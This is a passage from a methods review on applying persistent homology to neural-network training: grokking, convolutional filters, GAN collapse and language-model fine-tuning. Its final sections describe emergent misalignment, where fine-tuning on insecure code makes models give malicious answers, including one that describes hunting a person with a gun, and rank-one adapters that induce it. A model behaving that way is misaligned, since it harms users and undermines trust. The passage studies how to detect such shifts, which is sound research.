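During training, the complex at a fixed scale can lose simplices as well as gain them, because points move apart as well as together. Loops are therefore harder to track, since each complex may not contain the one before. Models also lose abilities as well as gain them. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) measured forgetting through changes in a network's predictions and found it throughout training, even when the data distribution never changed. Keeping every simplex that has ever appeared would make the complexes nested, but, as Liu and colleagues point out, the result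 would not separate the model's current abilities from those it has lost.

Zigzag persistence allows both gains and losses. Let K0, K1 and K2 be the complexes at three checkpoints, built on the same labelled points. The method inserts a bridge between neighbours, either their union or their intersection. With unions, the sequence is

K0 → K0 ∪ K1 ← K1 → K1 ∪ K2 ← K2,

where each arrow means that one complex lies inside the other. An algebraic theorem guarantees that the homology of such a sequence splits in exactly one way into intervals. Each interval is the unbroken run of stages over which one feature survives. Ordinary persistence is the special case in which every arrow points the same way.

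A drawback is that the method normally follows a single scale through time, whereas ordinary persistence covers all scales at one time. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing a distance threshold by joining each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, so expanding the cloud uniformly does not change which points are joined. They followed prompts through the layers of trained language models rather than through training, using intersections to connect successive layers. Short-lived features indicated that the prompts were rearranging quickly from layer to layer, and long-lived ones that they kept their relative positions. In all four models studied, the prompts rearranged rapidly in the early layers, kept stable relations in the middle layers, and rearranged again before the output. The same construction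 would work with checkpoints in place of layers.

Liu and colleagues warn that unions and intersections may give different continuations, and they advise computing both. A result in *A Differentiability Framework for Zigzag Persistent Homology via Linear Interpolation* (Ferrari, Bannwart and Biagetti, 2026) suggests that the choice matters less than their warning implies. Ferrari and colleagues add and remove simplices one at a time between checkpoints. They prove that, once the diagram's endpoints refer back to the original checkpoints, the order affects only features of zero length. Adding all the new simplices before removing any old ones passes through the union, and the reverse order passes through the intersection, so the two methods should disagree only about features that exist between checkpoints but at neither of them.

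A more serious weakness, which Ferrari and colleagues also note, is that zigzag persistence has no general stability theorem bounding how much the diagram can change when the complexes change slightly. Ordinary persistence has a stability theorem, which limits how far small errors in the distances can move births and deaths. In a zigzag built at a fixed scale r, an edge whose length fluctuates around r can enter and leave at successive checkpoints and cut one long interval into several short ones.

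### A complex built from capabilities

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed applying zigzag persistence to test results instead of activations. In their capability complex, each vertex stands for a single ability, such as adding two numbers. An edge stands for a relation or transfer between two abilities, and a filled face stands for a joint behaviour that its parts do not explain. Each of these cells has its own test, scored from 0 to 1 by taking the median over several prompt wordings and random seeds. A cell enters the complex if it and all the cells on its boundary reach a chosen threshold.

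Their worked example has four stages, L0 to L3, and uses no data:

- L0 has abilities a, b and c, with links a–b and b–c. It is connected and has no loop.
- L1 adds the link c–a, which closes a loop.
- L2 loses that link again, and the loop disappears.
- L3 adds an ability d with links c–d and d–a, which closes a loop through all four abilities.

The zigzag diagram has two separate intervals, one containing only L1 and one containing only L3, so the loop in L3 is not a continuation of the one in L1. The diagram cannot show whether the model has recovered an old ability or formed a new one, because that is a question about behaviour.

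Loops can also disappear for opposite reasons. The loop in L1 would vanish if the model forgot the link c–a, or if it learned to combine all three abilities, which would fill in the face. The loop count would be the same in both cases, so researchers who recorded only the count could mistake progress for forgetting. They also need to record which cell changed.

For these reasons, Liu and colleagues count a change in homology as evidence of a new capability only if performance also improves on an independent, held-out transfer task. This requirement matters because the complex is built from thresholded test scores. If the threshold is 0.8, a score that rises from 0.79 to 0.81 can add an edge and close a loop. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same artefact for all-or-nothing scores. Repeating the calculation over a range of thresholds helps expose it. The proposal is a careful template,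 but each study must still choose a null model, test statistic and correction for multiple tests to turn it into a working detector.

### The computing cost

A cloud of n points has n(n−1)/2 possible edges and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 possible triangles. Finding loops requires the triangles because they fill the loops. A cloud of 750 points has 280,875 possible edges and about 70 million possible triangles, and doubling the number of points multiplies the number of triangles by about eight. Finding cavities in the 750-point cloud would require about 13 billion tetrahedra.

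The standard algorithm builds a matrix with one column for each simplex, in order of entry. Each column lists the simplex's boundary. The algorithm then adds earlier columns to later ones to cancel entries. If a column cancels completely, its simplex creates a feature; otherwise, its simplex destroys one. Of the 70 million triangles, only 280,126 destroy a loop. The rest create two-dimensional features, which are not needed to study loops.

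Ripser, the program that Malhotra and colleagues used, avoids most of this work and still gives the exact diagram. It solves an equivalent problem, called cohomology, using the transposed matrix. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), which describes a version for graphics processors, explains that this saves memory because the columns then stand for edges instead of triangles. *Ripser* (2019) compares other shortcuts, including recomputing matrix entries instead of storing them and skipping pairs of simplices that need no reduction. Ripser also stops at the enclosing radius, the smallest distance within which at least one point can reach all the others. Every hole has filled in by that scale, so stopping there loses nothing. Stopping earlier saves more work but misses loops that form later and leaves others without a recorded death.

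Memory can still run out. *Unreduced Persistence Diagrams for Topological Machine Learning* (2025) reports a large example that Ripser could not complete. The paper's method, which skips the reduction, took about 112 hours on that example. On complete clouds, it used a thirteenth of Ripser's memory on average. However, the resulting diagram is a different summary that does not give the true births and deaths.

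The newer exact algorithm in Kapulkin and Kershaw's *RedZeD* (2026) is much faster for loops because it avoids listing most of the triangles that create unwanted features. With 400 points there are about 10.5 million of these triangles, and the program examined fewer than 300,000 of them in the worst case tested. The table gives Kapulkin and Kershaw's September 2026 figures for H1 on a laptop with 64 GB of memory.

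| Data | Points | Ripser | RedZeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy circle | 3,800 | 292 s, 16,500 MiB | 3.87 s, 231 MiB |
| Random points in 10 dimensions | 6,000 | 86.5 s, 4,400 MiB | 1.12 s, 258 MiB |
| Standard benchmark (o3_1024) | 1,024 | 0.90 s, 145 MiB | 0.06 s, 16 MiB |
| Random distances | 450 | 251 s, 2,070 MiB | 0.40 s, 31 MiB |

RedZeD was faster in 21 of 22 tests, though Kapulkin and Kershaw found smaller gains for cavities and higher-dimensional holes. Running time depends heavily on the data as well as on the number of points. Ripser took longer on 450 points with random distances than on 6,000 random points in space. For an ordinary cloud of 750 points, either program probably needs about a second or less. A training study is demanding because it repeats this computation many times. With 100 checkpoints, five layers and 64 subsamples, it requires 32,000 diagrams before any null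 models.

### What subsampling and landmarks lose

Larger clouds need thinning first, for example by drawing several random subsamples and combining the results. Sixty-four subsamples of 160 points contain about 43 million triangles, fewer than a single cloud of 750 points. *Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology* (2014) converts each diagram into a set of functions, called a landscape, and averages the landscapes. *Approximating Persistent Homology for Large Datasets* (2022) shows that the mean of the subsample diagrams can approximate the diagram of the full cloud well. Malhotra and colleagues averaged numerical summaries instead. A subsample is sparser than the full cloud, so its components merge at larger distances. Results are therefore comparable only between subsamples of equal size.

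Another approach is to compute one diagram from a set of representative points, called landmarks. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues reduced one cloud of 20,480 filters to 2,000 landmarks, which cut the possible triangles from about 1.4 trillion to 1.3 billion. *A Comparison Framework for Interleaved Persistence Modules* (2018) proves a bound on the resulting error. If every point of the full cloud lies within δ of a landmark, restoring the missing points lowers each birth and death by at most 2δ, and any feature that appears in only one of the two diagrams has a lifetime of at most 2δ. (The paper has δ in place of 2δ, which corresponds to measuring scale by the radius of balls around the points instead of the distance between them.) The factor is 2 because restored points can narrow a gap from both sides. If two landmarks are a distance of 2 apart and each has a neighbour at distance δ on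 the side facing the other, the gap closes at 2 − 2δ instead of 2.

Researchers can use the bound by computing δ for their own landmarks and distrusting any loop with a lifetime below 2δ. *Topological Autoencoders* (2019) applies the same reasoning to random subsamples. A subsample's diagram can be far from the full one only if some data point lies far from every point in the subsample. Such points are common in high dimensions, where distances tend to be similar, so the guarantee may cover only very long-lived loops. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound.

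The method of choosing landmarks introduces its own errors. Stolz (2021), in *Outlier-robust subsampling techniques for persistent homology*, notes that random selection favours dense parts of the cloud, so it may miss a sparse stretch of a ring and break the loop. The maxmin method repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen, which covers the cloud evenly but also selects outliers. A few stray points inside a ring can make its loop die early. Stolz proposes a selection method that resists outliers and finds that it does better on noisy data when there are few landmarks. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues reduced the problem of outliers by removing the most isolated filters before choosing landmarks.

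Choosing new landmarks at each checkpoint can itself change the diagram and raise the velocity. Using the same neurons or prompts as landmarks throughout training removes this effect, but they may cover the cloud less well as it moves, so δ needs recalculating at every checkpoint.

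## What persistent homology has detected in small networks

Modular addition is a good first test of persistent homology because researchers already know that a trained network arranges the numbers in circles. They can therefore predict which feature should appear, and in which layer, before computing any persistence diagrams.

### Why modular addition should produce a loop

Addition modulo n works like adding angles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, describe the learned embedding of a number a, in a network that uses frequency f, as the point

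(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)).

Adding b rotates a number's position on the circle by 2πfb/n, so adding 1 repeatedly returns to the start after n steps. When n is prime, every frequency f from 1 to n − 1 spaces the numbers evenly around the circle, and the choice of f changes only their order. The embedding should therefore have one connected component and one loop.

The next layer can have a different shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the summed inputs to the first layer of neurons after the embedding, grouping neurons that share a frequency. In transformers, and in simpler networks that add the two embeddings, these sums formed a filled disc, which has no loop. In networks that place the two embeddings side by side, they formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which has two loops and a cavity. So the number of loops can change from one to zero or two between neighbouring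 layers of a network that works correctly.

Why training produces a circle is less clear. A classifier could instead place all its classes equally far apart, but for 97 classes this takes 96 dimensions, while a circle takes two. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) calculate in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that equal separation lowers the loss by an amount that stays bounded as the number of classes grows, whereas the circle lowers the weight-decay penalty by an amount proportional to that number. With enough weight decay, the circle therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty. Their analysis covers a single circle and assumes that the last layer already has only two effective dimensions.

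Real networks often use several frequencies at once. Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, used five. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually scattered around the others, so the combined cloud may not look like one clean ring.

### The rise in persistence during grokking

Tang and colleagues trained 45 transformers and 45 multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers). They trained each architecture with five random seeds for every combination of prime (113, 149 or 197) and training set size (20%, 25% or 30% of all possible sums).

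With modulus 197, the transformers learned their training sums within a few thousand steps. Those trained on 30% of the sums generalised around steps 15,000 to 20,000, and those trained on 20% around steps 35,000 to 45,000. Maximum H1 persistence in the embedding stayed at about 0.08 while the networks memorised, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as test accuracy rose. Total H1 persistence rose from about 20 to between 30 and 50. The topological change came later in the networks that generalised later, so it did not simply occur after a fixed amount of training. The other two primes gave the same pattern.

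A lifetime of 0.25 is still short compared with the lifetime of about 1.7 for a loop of 197 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Tang and colleagues normalised their clouds, so the scales should be roughly comparable. Several overlapping frequencies and leftover noise probably account for most of the difference. The diagrams show one loop that stands out from the rest, but they don't show that the embedding is a circle.

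In the perceptrons' third hidden layer, maximum persistence rose at grokking with both modulus 149 and modulus 197. Total persistence fell from about 15 to between 8 and 10 with modulus 149, but rose with modulus 197. Someone tracking only total persistence would therefore not have known which direction of change to expect.

### Shuffled labels, handwritten digits and rival measurements

Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels to test whether the loop depends on generalisation or only on long training. Transformers still grokked with up to 10% of the labels shuffled. With 20% or more, they memorised the training set but did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the topological transition faded. The rank correlation between test accuracy and maximum H1 persistence in the embedding was 0.77 with clean labels and 0.08 with 20% shuffled.

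Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. In a run that groks, almost any quantity that changes at the right time will correlate with test accuracy, and in a run that fails, accuracy barely moves, so there is little to correlate with. The persistence curves are more informative because they suggest that memorising does not produce the loop, at least in this task. They do not show that the loop causes generalisation, because nobody tested the effect of removing it. The causal evidence comes from Nanda and colleagues, who deleted individual frequencies and saw the loss rise.

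Tang and colleagues also looked at MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the *Omnigrok* set-up with several sizes of initial weights. Maximum H1 persistence rose slowly and noisily. Total persistence peaked around steps 25,000 to 50,000 and then declined, and no single loop dominated. This isn't quite a failed detection, because test accuracy also rose gradually in these runs, so there was no abrupt change in behaviour to find. There is also no particular reason to expect ten kinds of digit to produce a loop.

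Two other measurements also detected grokking. Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the data vary in around each point. In the transformers, it rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation and dropped to about 5 at grokking. This was a larger relative change than the one in maximum persistence, but the dimension was measured on the second layer's activations and the persistence on the embedding. Fourier analysis, which splits the embedding into frequencies, showed a few frequencies coming to dominate. Tang and colleagues illustrated this Fourier result with a single run.

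They argue that persistent homology has the advantage of capturing local and global structure together. This fairly describes what the diagram contains, but they did not test whether the method detects grokking earlier or more reliably than the other two.

### Whether the loop gives early warning

A topological summary would be most useful if it changed before the network generalised. To look for a delay, Tang and colleagues calculated the changes in test accuracy and in persistence between checkpoints, then found the time shift that best aligned the two series. Persistence changed about 1,000 steps after accuracy in the transformers, and at about the same time as accuracy in the perceptrons. The lag in the transformers is only two checkpoints, but it appeared consistently across the runs that grokked.

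Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first learns a working solution, and that the solution's geometry becomes more orderly afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with two other accounts. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method was growing long before test loss fell. Tan and colleagues argue that the last layer's weights organise first, the embeddings then align with them, and only then can the network generalise perfectly.

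The accounts may be compatible, because a circle can exist for a long time before persistent homology shows it clearly. Suppose the numbers already lie on a circle of radius 1, but memorisation has also given each number its own random component of length s, in dimensions outside the circle's plane. In high dimensions, these components are nearly perpendicular, so they add about 2s² to every squared distance. The loop is born at about √2·s and dies at about √(3 + 2s²). With s = 3, it is born at 4.24 and dies at 4.58. Rescaling the points to length 1 leaves a lifetime of about 0.11, compared with 1.7 for the clean circle and about 0.08 for the transformers before grokking.

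On this reading, maximum persistence rises mainly when weight decay removes what the network memorised, which is also about when test performance improves. It would therefore be a good marker of the change but a poor early warning. A measure built around the known frequencies can detect the circle sooner because it ignores the other dimensions.

### Circles of convolutional filters

Image networks are a second case with an expected shape. Their early layers use small filters, often 3 × 3 grids of weights, that slide across the picture. Many filters respond to edges, and because an edge can face in any direction, turning a filter through every direction traces out a circle. In 2019 Gabrielsson and Carlsson found such circles among trained filters, but they identified them by eye from finished diagrams. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues asked when the circles form.

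They trained 100 networks on MNIST and 60 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every 100 iterations, they pooled the filters from all the networks and kept only those in the densest parts of the resulting point cloud. For the first layer on MNIST, this left 1,920 of 6,400 filters. They then used their entropy criterion to label diagrams as dispersed or condensed, and left the rest unclassified. The table gives the approximate training iterations at which each label applied.

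| Filters | Dispersed | Condensed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | up to 100 | after 500 |
| MNIST, second layer | after 3,000, with gaps | before 500 |
| CIFAR-10, first layer | before 500 | from 11,100 |
| CIFAR-10, second layer | before 400 | 1,200 to 5,700 |

On MNIST, a long-lived loop was visible in the first layer by iteration 300, and a second appeared from iteration 6,000. The networks' accuracy was still rising quickly until about iteration 1,000, so the first loop formed before they had finished learning the task. On CIFAR-10, the first layer met the condensation criterion, which marks the same kind of structure, slightly after accuracy levelled off at around iteration 10,000.

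Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues describe both first-layer changes as sharp phase transitions. "Sharp" fits MNIST, where the change took about 400 iterations, but is a poor description of CIFAR-10, where the diagrams spent more than 10,000 iterations, over half of the run, between the two labels. The results for the two datasets are also hard to compare because the optimisers, some layer details and the criterion differed.

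Discarding the short-lived loops left so few in the condensed diagrams that they met the chosen condition automatically. Counting the loops above the cutoff would therefore have given the same labels, without the theorem behind the criterion.

The second layer on MNIST changed in the opposite direction, from a few loops to many. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that deeper filters form a more complex shape. That may be right, but the pattern did not recur on CIFAR-10, where the second layer condensed for a while and then mostly fell into neither class. There was no prior prediction for this layer, and without a comparison against random filters it is hard to tell a complex shape from an irregular cloud.

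Pooling filters across networks limits all four results. One MNIST network has only 64 first-layer filters, too few to fill out a circle reliably. The experiments describe what a population of networks learns and do not show that any single network contains a circle, so someone monitoring one training run could not use the method in this form.

### Correct, fixed-random and changing-random labels

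In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, Gogulapati (2026) set up a harder comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images in ten classes. Some networks were trained on the correct labels, some on labels shuffled once at the start, which they could only memorise, and some on labels reshuffled at every epoch, which left nothing lasting to learn. Each kind of label was used with the same five random seeds, for a total of 15 networks. The three networks sharing a seed started with identical weights and received the images in the same order.

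Gogulapati computed persistence diagrams for the neurons' incoming weights in five layers, with and without row normalisation, at 22 checkpoints over 100 epochs. The main measure, fixed in the study's configuration, was total H1 persistence in the third layer with row normalisation, averaged over training. The table also gives this measure for the fourth layer.

| Labels | Training labels fitted | Test accuracy | H1 total, third layer | H1 total, fourth layer |
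|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.5% | 89.4% | 4.36 | 5.22 |
| Fixed random | 67.9% | 10.3% | 2.74 | 5.13 |
| Changing random | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2.58 | 4.12 |

In the third layer, the network trained on correct labels had the highest value in all five seeds. But networks trained on the two kinds of random labels had similar values, even though one group had memorised two-thirds of its labels and the other had learned nothing. In the fourth layer, the values for correct and fixed random labels barely differed on average, and by the final epoch the total was higher for the fixed random labels (6.03 against 4.62).

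Even the consistent third-layer difference failed the study's significance test. With only five seeds, no difference, however large, could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The test takes the difference between two kinds of labels within each seed, which gives five numbers. If the labels made no difference, each number would be as likely to be positive as negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The strongest possible result is for all five numbers to have the same sign, which happens in two of the 32 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

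Gogulapati also corrected for having made seven comparisons, which raised the p-value to 0.4375. With that correction, a significant result would have required at least nine seeds. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence about whether the difference is real. A conventional 95% interval for the gap between correct and fixed random labels, which makes stronger assumptions, runs from 1.31 to 1.92, well above zero.

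To test whether topology reveals the kind of labels early in training, Gogulapati averaged measurements from the first five epochs and trained a simple classifier on four seeds at a time, testing it on the three networks from the remaining seed. The topological features gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the three kinds of labels) of 60.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Ordinary diagnostics, such as the loss, weight norms and distances between neurons, gave 66.7%, and both sets together gave 60.0%.

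The gap between 60.0% and 66.7% is one network out of 15, too small a difference to show that ordinary diagnostics are better. The classifier also had 1,090 topological features and only 12 networks to learn from. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that topology adds anything.

The task may have left little room for improvement. By epoch 5, both groups with random labels still had a loss of 2.303, the same as a model that gives every class equal probability, while the group with correct labels had reached 0.282. The loss alone was therefore enough to identify the networks with correct labels, and guessing between the other two groups would bring the average accuracy to 66.7%. Topology did not improve on that score, which would have required detecting an internal difference between two groups that still behaved alike.

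### Collapsing image generators

A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. A common failure is mode collapse, a clear change in behaviour in which the generator produces nearly the same image whatever numbers it receives.

In *Training dynamics of GANs through the lens of persistent homology*, Corradini, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of generator for 400 epochs on digits, photographs and faces. At each epoch, they picked 100 widely spaced generated images and computed their persistence diagram. They measured the Wasserstein distance from this diagram to the real images' diagram and to the previous epoch's diagram.

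In a convolutional generator trained on the digit 3, the H0 distance jumped at about epoch 330 and stayed high, and from then on the generator produced only one kind of image. When the same design was trained on the digits 3 and 7, the distance made a similar jump at about epoch 210 and further jumps later. Loops and cavities mattered much less than the connected components that H0 tracks.

It makes sense that the collapse showed up in H0, because H0 lifetimes all shrink together if the images become alike. The average distance between generated images would probably have shown the collapse too, but Corradini and colleagues did not include it as a comparison. They did compare topology with intrinsic dimension and the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. Both of these measures also behaved abnormally during the collapse on the digits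 3 and 7.

Corradini and colleagues' strongest evidence for topology comes from another convolutional generator, trained on one class of photographs. The two standard measures settled early and suggested successful training, while the topological distances stayed unstable and the images were visibly poor. However, they judged both failure and collapse by looking at samples, and they report no false alarm rate. In one generator of cat photographs, the H0 distance rose suddenly at epoch 380, which they interpret as instability rather than collapse. A jump is therefore a reason to look at the images, but it isn't enough to identify what went wrong.

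These diagrams are computed from the generator's outputs, so a change in the summary is close to a change in behaviour. Studies of weights and filters need separate tests to link the two.

Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, used a similar distance between successive epochs to decide when to stop training. They built a graph from the correlations between neurons' activations and stopped when its loops no longer changed much. In one MNIST comparison, this rule stopped training about three epochs earlier than the usual method, which is based on validation accuracy, and gave 1.6 percentage points higher test accuracy. In a second comparison, its accuracy was 0.7 points lower. Replacing the graph summary with a standard persistence diagram made training run about 22 epochs longer than with the usual method. The rule detects that the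 network has settled, but when it does so depends heavily on which summary is used.

### What a known shape contributes

When the shape is known in advance, the researcher has few choices to make. For modular addition, theory specifies the layer, the kind of feature and the direction of change. Without such a theory, the researcher has to choose among several layers, at least two kinds of feature and several summaries, any of which can rise or fall. There is a pattern in the second-layer filters, and another in Gogulapati's fourth layer, where the order is reversed, but without a theory nobody can say whether either is the expected one.

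An abrupt change in behaviour also makes detection easier. Grokking and mode collapse both have a definite time when the topological summary should change. In the MNIST runs of Tang and colleagues, accuracy improved gradually, and a gradual topological change is much harder to distinguish from the ordinary drift of training.

Persistent homology is less necessary when researchers already know what shape to look for. Once they know that the numbers lie on circles, they can measure the frequencies directly and may see the circles sooner. The method would be most valuable if it caught a change in behaviour that simpler measurements missed, on a task whose shape nobody knows. The unstable photograph generator comes closest, but it still needs a comparison with a basic measurement such as the average distance between images.

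## Persistent homology and behaviour during language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a harder test of persistent homology than modular addition, because nobody knows in advance what shape a language model's activations should have or how fine-tuning should change it. It is also a more useful test, because developers fine-tune a model to change how it behaves. Malhotra and colleagues have made the most direct attempt so far to compare the topology of language models with their behaviour during fine-tuning.

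### Four models and three kinds of training data

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models. Three of them, TinyLlama, Gemma-3 and Mistral, were base models, trained only to continue text. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, had already been trained to follow instructions. They took the fine-tuning data from a standard collection of paired answers in which people had marked the one they preferred, and trained each model on preferred answers of three kinds: helpful ones, harmless ones and a mixture. They used LoRA with rank-8 updates, for 300 steps in the two smallest models and 400 in the others.

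Malhotra and colleagues used the 750 fixed prompts to compute a persistence diagram for each subsample, layer and checkpoint, and reduced each diagram to 41 numbers. Nineteen describe the components, 21 describe the loops, and one is the ratio of loops to components. These numbers include persistent entropy and the averages and spreads of births, deaths and lifetimes. Most of the reported results come from the fourth of the five layers and from the harmful prompts.

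### The early peak

In every model, the topological velocity of the loops rose, peaked and fell within the first few dozen steps. The table gives the range of results across the three kinds of training data. The p-values test whether an unusually large share of the movement fell in the first third of training, compared with a null model that shuffles the order of the checkpoints.

| Model | Parameters | p-value | Topology peaks at step | Outputs peak at step | Refusals |
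|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.002–0.003 | not listed | not listed | 2–3% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 0.024–0.12 | 15–20 | 20 | 2–3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.008–0.010 | 5–10 | 5–15 | 8–40% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | about 0.001 | 5–10 | 10 | 2–3% |

The early concentration was significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data. The exception was Gemma trained on helpful answers. When Malhotra and colleagues repeated the Gemma runs with three random seeds, all nine runs exceeded the null, so the peak is reproducible.

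But the shuffled null is easy to reject. Suppose a model covers half the remaining distance to its final state between each checkpoint and the next. Over nine intervals, almost 88% of its movement falls in the first third, whereas shuffling would spread it about evenly. A model that converges smoothly would therefore pass the test, so passing is not evidence of a change of regime.

Malhotra and colleagues also found the early peak in three simpler measurements: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points. In Gemma, the variance and the movement of the centre fell back to their floor by about step 35, while the topological velocity stayed higher. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology detects a continuing reorganisation that the simpler statistics miss.

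That may be right, but the comparison is biased towards topology. If each prompt's vector moves a little in its own direction, the movements largely cancel in the average and the centre barely shifts, but the Wasserstein distance still adds up the changes in many short-lived loops. A fairer comparison would use the average distance each prompt's vector moves between checkpoints. If that also stayed high after step 35, the longer tail would not be a reason to prefer topology.

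### Whether learning-rate warm-up could cause the peak

*Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) describes warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate, often linearly, from zero to its target. Warm-up could by itself produce a rise and fall in velocity. If it lasted ten steps, the average learning rate would be 30% of its target over the first five steps, 80% over the next five, and 100% after that. The distance the model moved between successive checkpoints would grow at first, then shrink as the model settled.

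Malhotra and colleagues give a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ but do not mention whether they used warm-up, so warm-up remains a possible cause of the peaks. It probably doesn't explain them fully, because Gemma peaked at steps 15 to 20 and Mistral at steps 5 to 10 with the same stated learning rate. If warm-up had taken up a fixed share of each run, Mistral would have peaked later than Gemma, since its run was longer. Repeating one run at a constant learning rate would show whether the peak depends on warm-up. Dividing the velocity by the distance the weights moved would show whether topology changed unusually fast for the size of the update.

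Malhotra and colleagues also report that the peak comes earlier in larger models. Checkpoints were five steps apart, so the evidence is only that two larger models peaked earlier than two small ones. The models also come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

### Telling the training objectives apart

A useful detector would distinguish a model learning to be harmless from one learning to be helpful, but the topological features could not do this during the early peak. Malhotra and colleagues trained three of the models on each of three kinds of data with three seeds, giving nine runs per model. For each model, they measured how far apart the three groups of runs were and compared this with the separation under all 1,680 ways of dividing the nine runs into three labelled groups of three. The p-value was 0.92 for Gemma, 0.93 for Mistral and 0.998 for TinyLlama.

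P-values so close to 1 are odd, because they mean that the real groups differed less from each other than almost all the random groups did. This is probably because the seed mattered more than the training data. Each real group contains one run from each seed, so differences between seeds cancel out, while most random groups have an uneven mix of seeds. Comparing the kinds of data within each seed would have been a more sensitive test and might have found a small difference that this one missed.

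By the end of training, the three kinds of data had produced different values, and in Gemma some loop features differed by one to two standard deviations. All three kinds of data moved the topology in much the same direction, and harmless data generally moved it furthest. But there was only one run for each model and kind of data. Swapping the labels of three runs leaves the total distance between them unchanged, so the permutation test cannot give a p-value. A second run on different helpful examples might have ended as far from the first helpful run as the harmless run did.

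### Refusals and changes in output

Malhotra and colleagues measured behaviour by how often the models refused harmful requests. The three base models refused about 2–3% of the time throughout, or one or two of the 60 test prompts, which the researchers treat as the noise floor. In Phi-3, refusals rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data. The early topological peak appeared in all four models, so it can't by itself predict a change in refusals.

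Phi-3's topology also changed differently during fine-tuning. The entropy of its components rose, while in the base models it fell. Malhotra and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's earlier instruction training. But they studied only one instruction-trained model, so any other peculiarity of Phi-3 could explain the difference equally well.

Refusal is a coarse measure, and the models' outputs did change in other ways. Malhotra and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities at successive checkpoints. In nine runs of Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral, the topological measure peaked one checkpoint before this divergence in five and at the same checkpoint in four.

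This is weak evidence that topology changes first. One checkpoint, or five steps, is the smallest lead the experiment could detect. Without the four ties, the five remaining results all go in the same direction, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, the same as for Gogulapati's five seeds. Runs of the same model are also not fully independent. A peak marks when something changed fastest, not when it began to change. Because both peaks fell within the first 20 steps, they may simply reflect the same large early updates to the weights.

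### Emergent misalignment as a test case

A stronger test requires a clear change in behaviour. The best-known candidate is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, as Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Wang and colleagues found an internal "toxic persona" feature whose activity predicts whether a model will become misaligned in this way. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

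Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked two versions of one model to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one fine-tuned on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

Emergent misalignment suits this purpose because researchers already have standard questions for measuring it and harmless datasets as controls. But it occurs less reliably than grokking. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice has produced it in much smaller models.

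Emergent misalignment may not appear abruptly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually grew steadily as the training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, and found no run with clearly better behaviour at a similar loss.

A common way to score misalignment is to have another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and to count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. These cut-offs can make a gradual decline look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate. It proposes measuring eight kinds of misaligned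 behaviour separately, along with capability, coherence and refusal.

### Rank-one adapters and order parameters

In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a very small change to a model's weights. They used a rank-one LoRA adapter, in which B is a single column and A a single row. The adapter adds B to the output in proportion to the dot product of A and the input. Researchers can therefore follow the whole adapter's training by tracking these two vectors.

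*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turner and colleagues looked for a turning point. At each step t, they computed the cosine of the angle between two displacements from the current vector, one to the vector five steps later and one to the vector five steps earlier. The cosine is −1 for a straight path, 0 for a right-angled turn and 1 for a complete reversal. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), within a narrow window of steps the models learned the direction that causes misalignment, and the transition appeared in both the weights and the behaviour.

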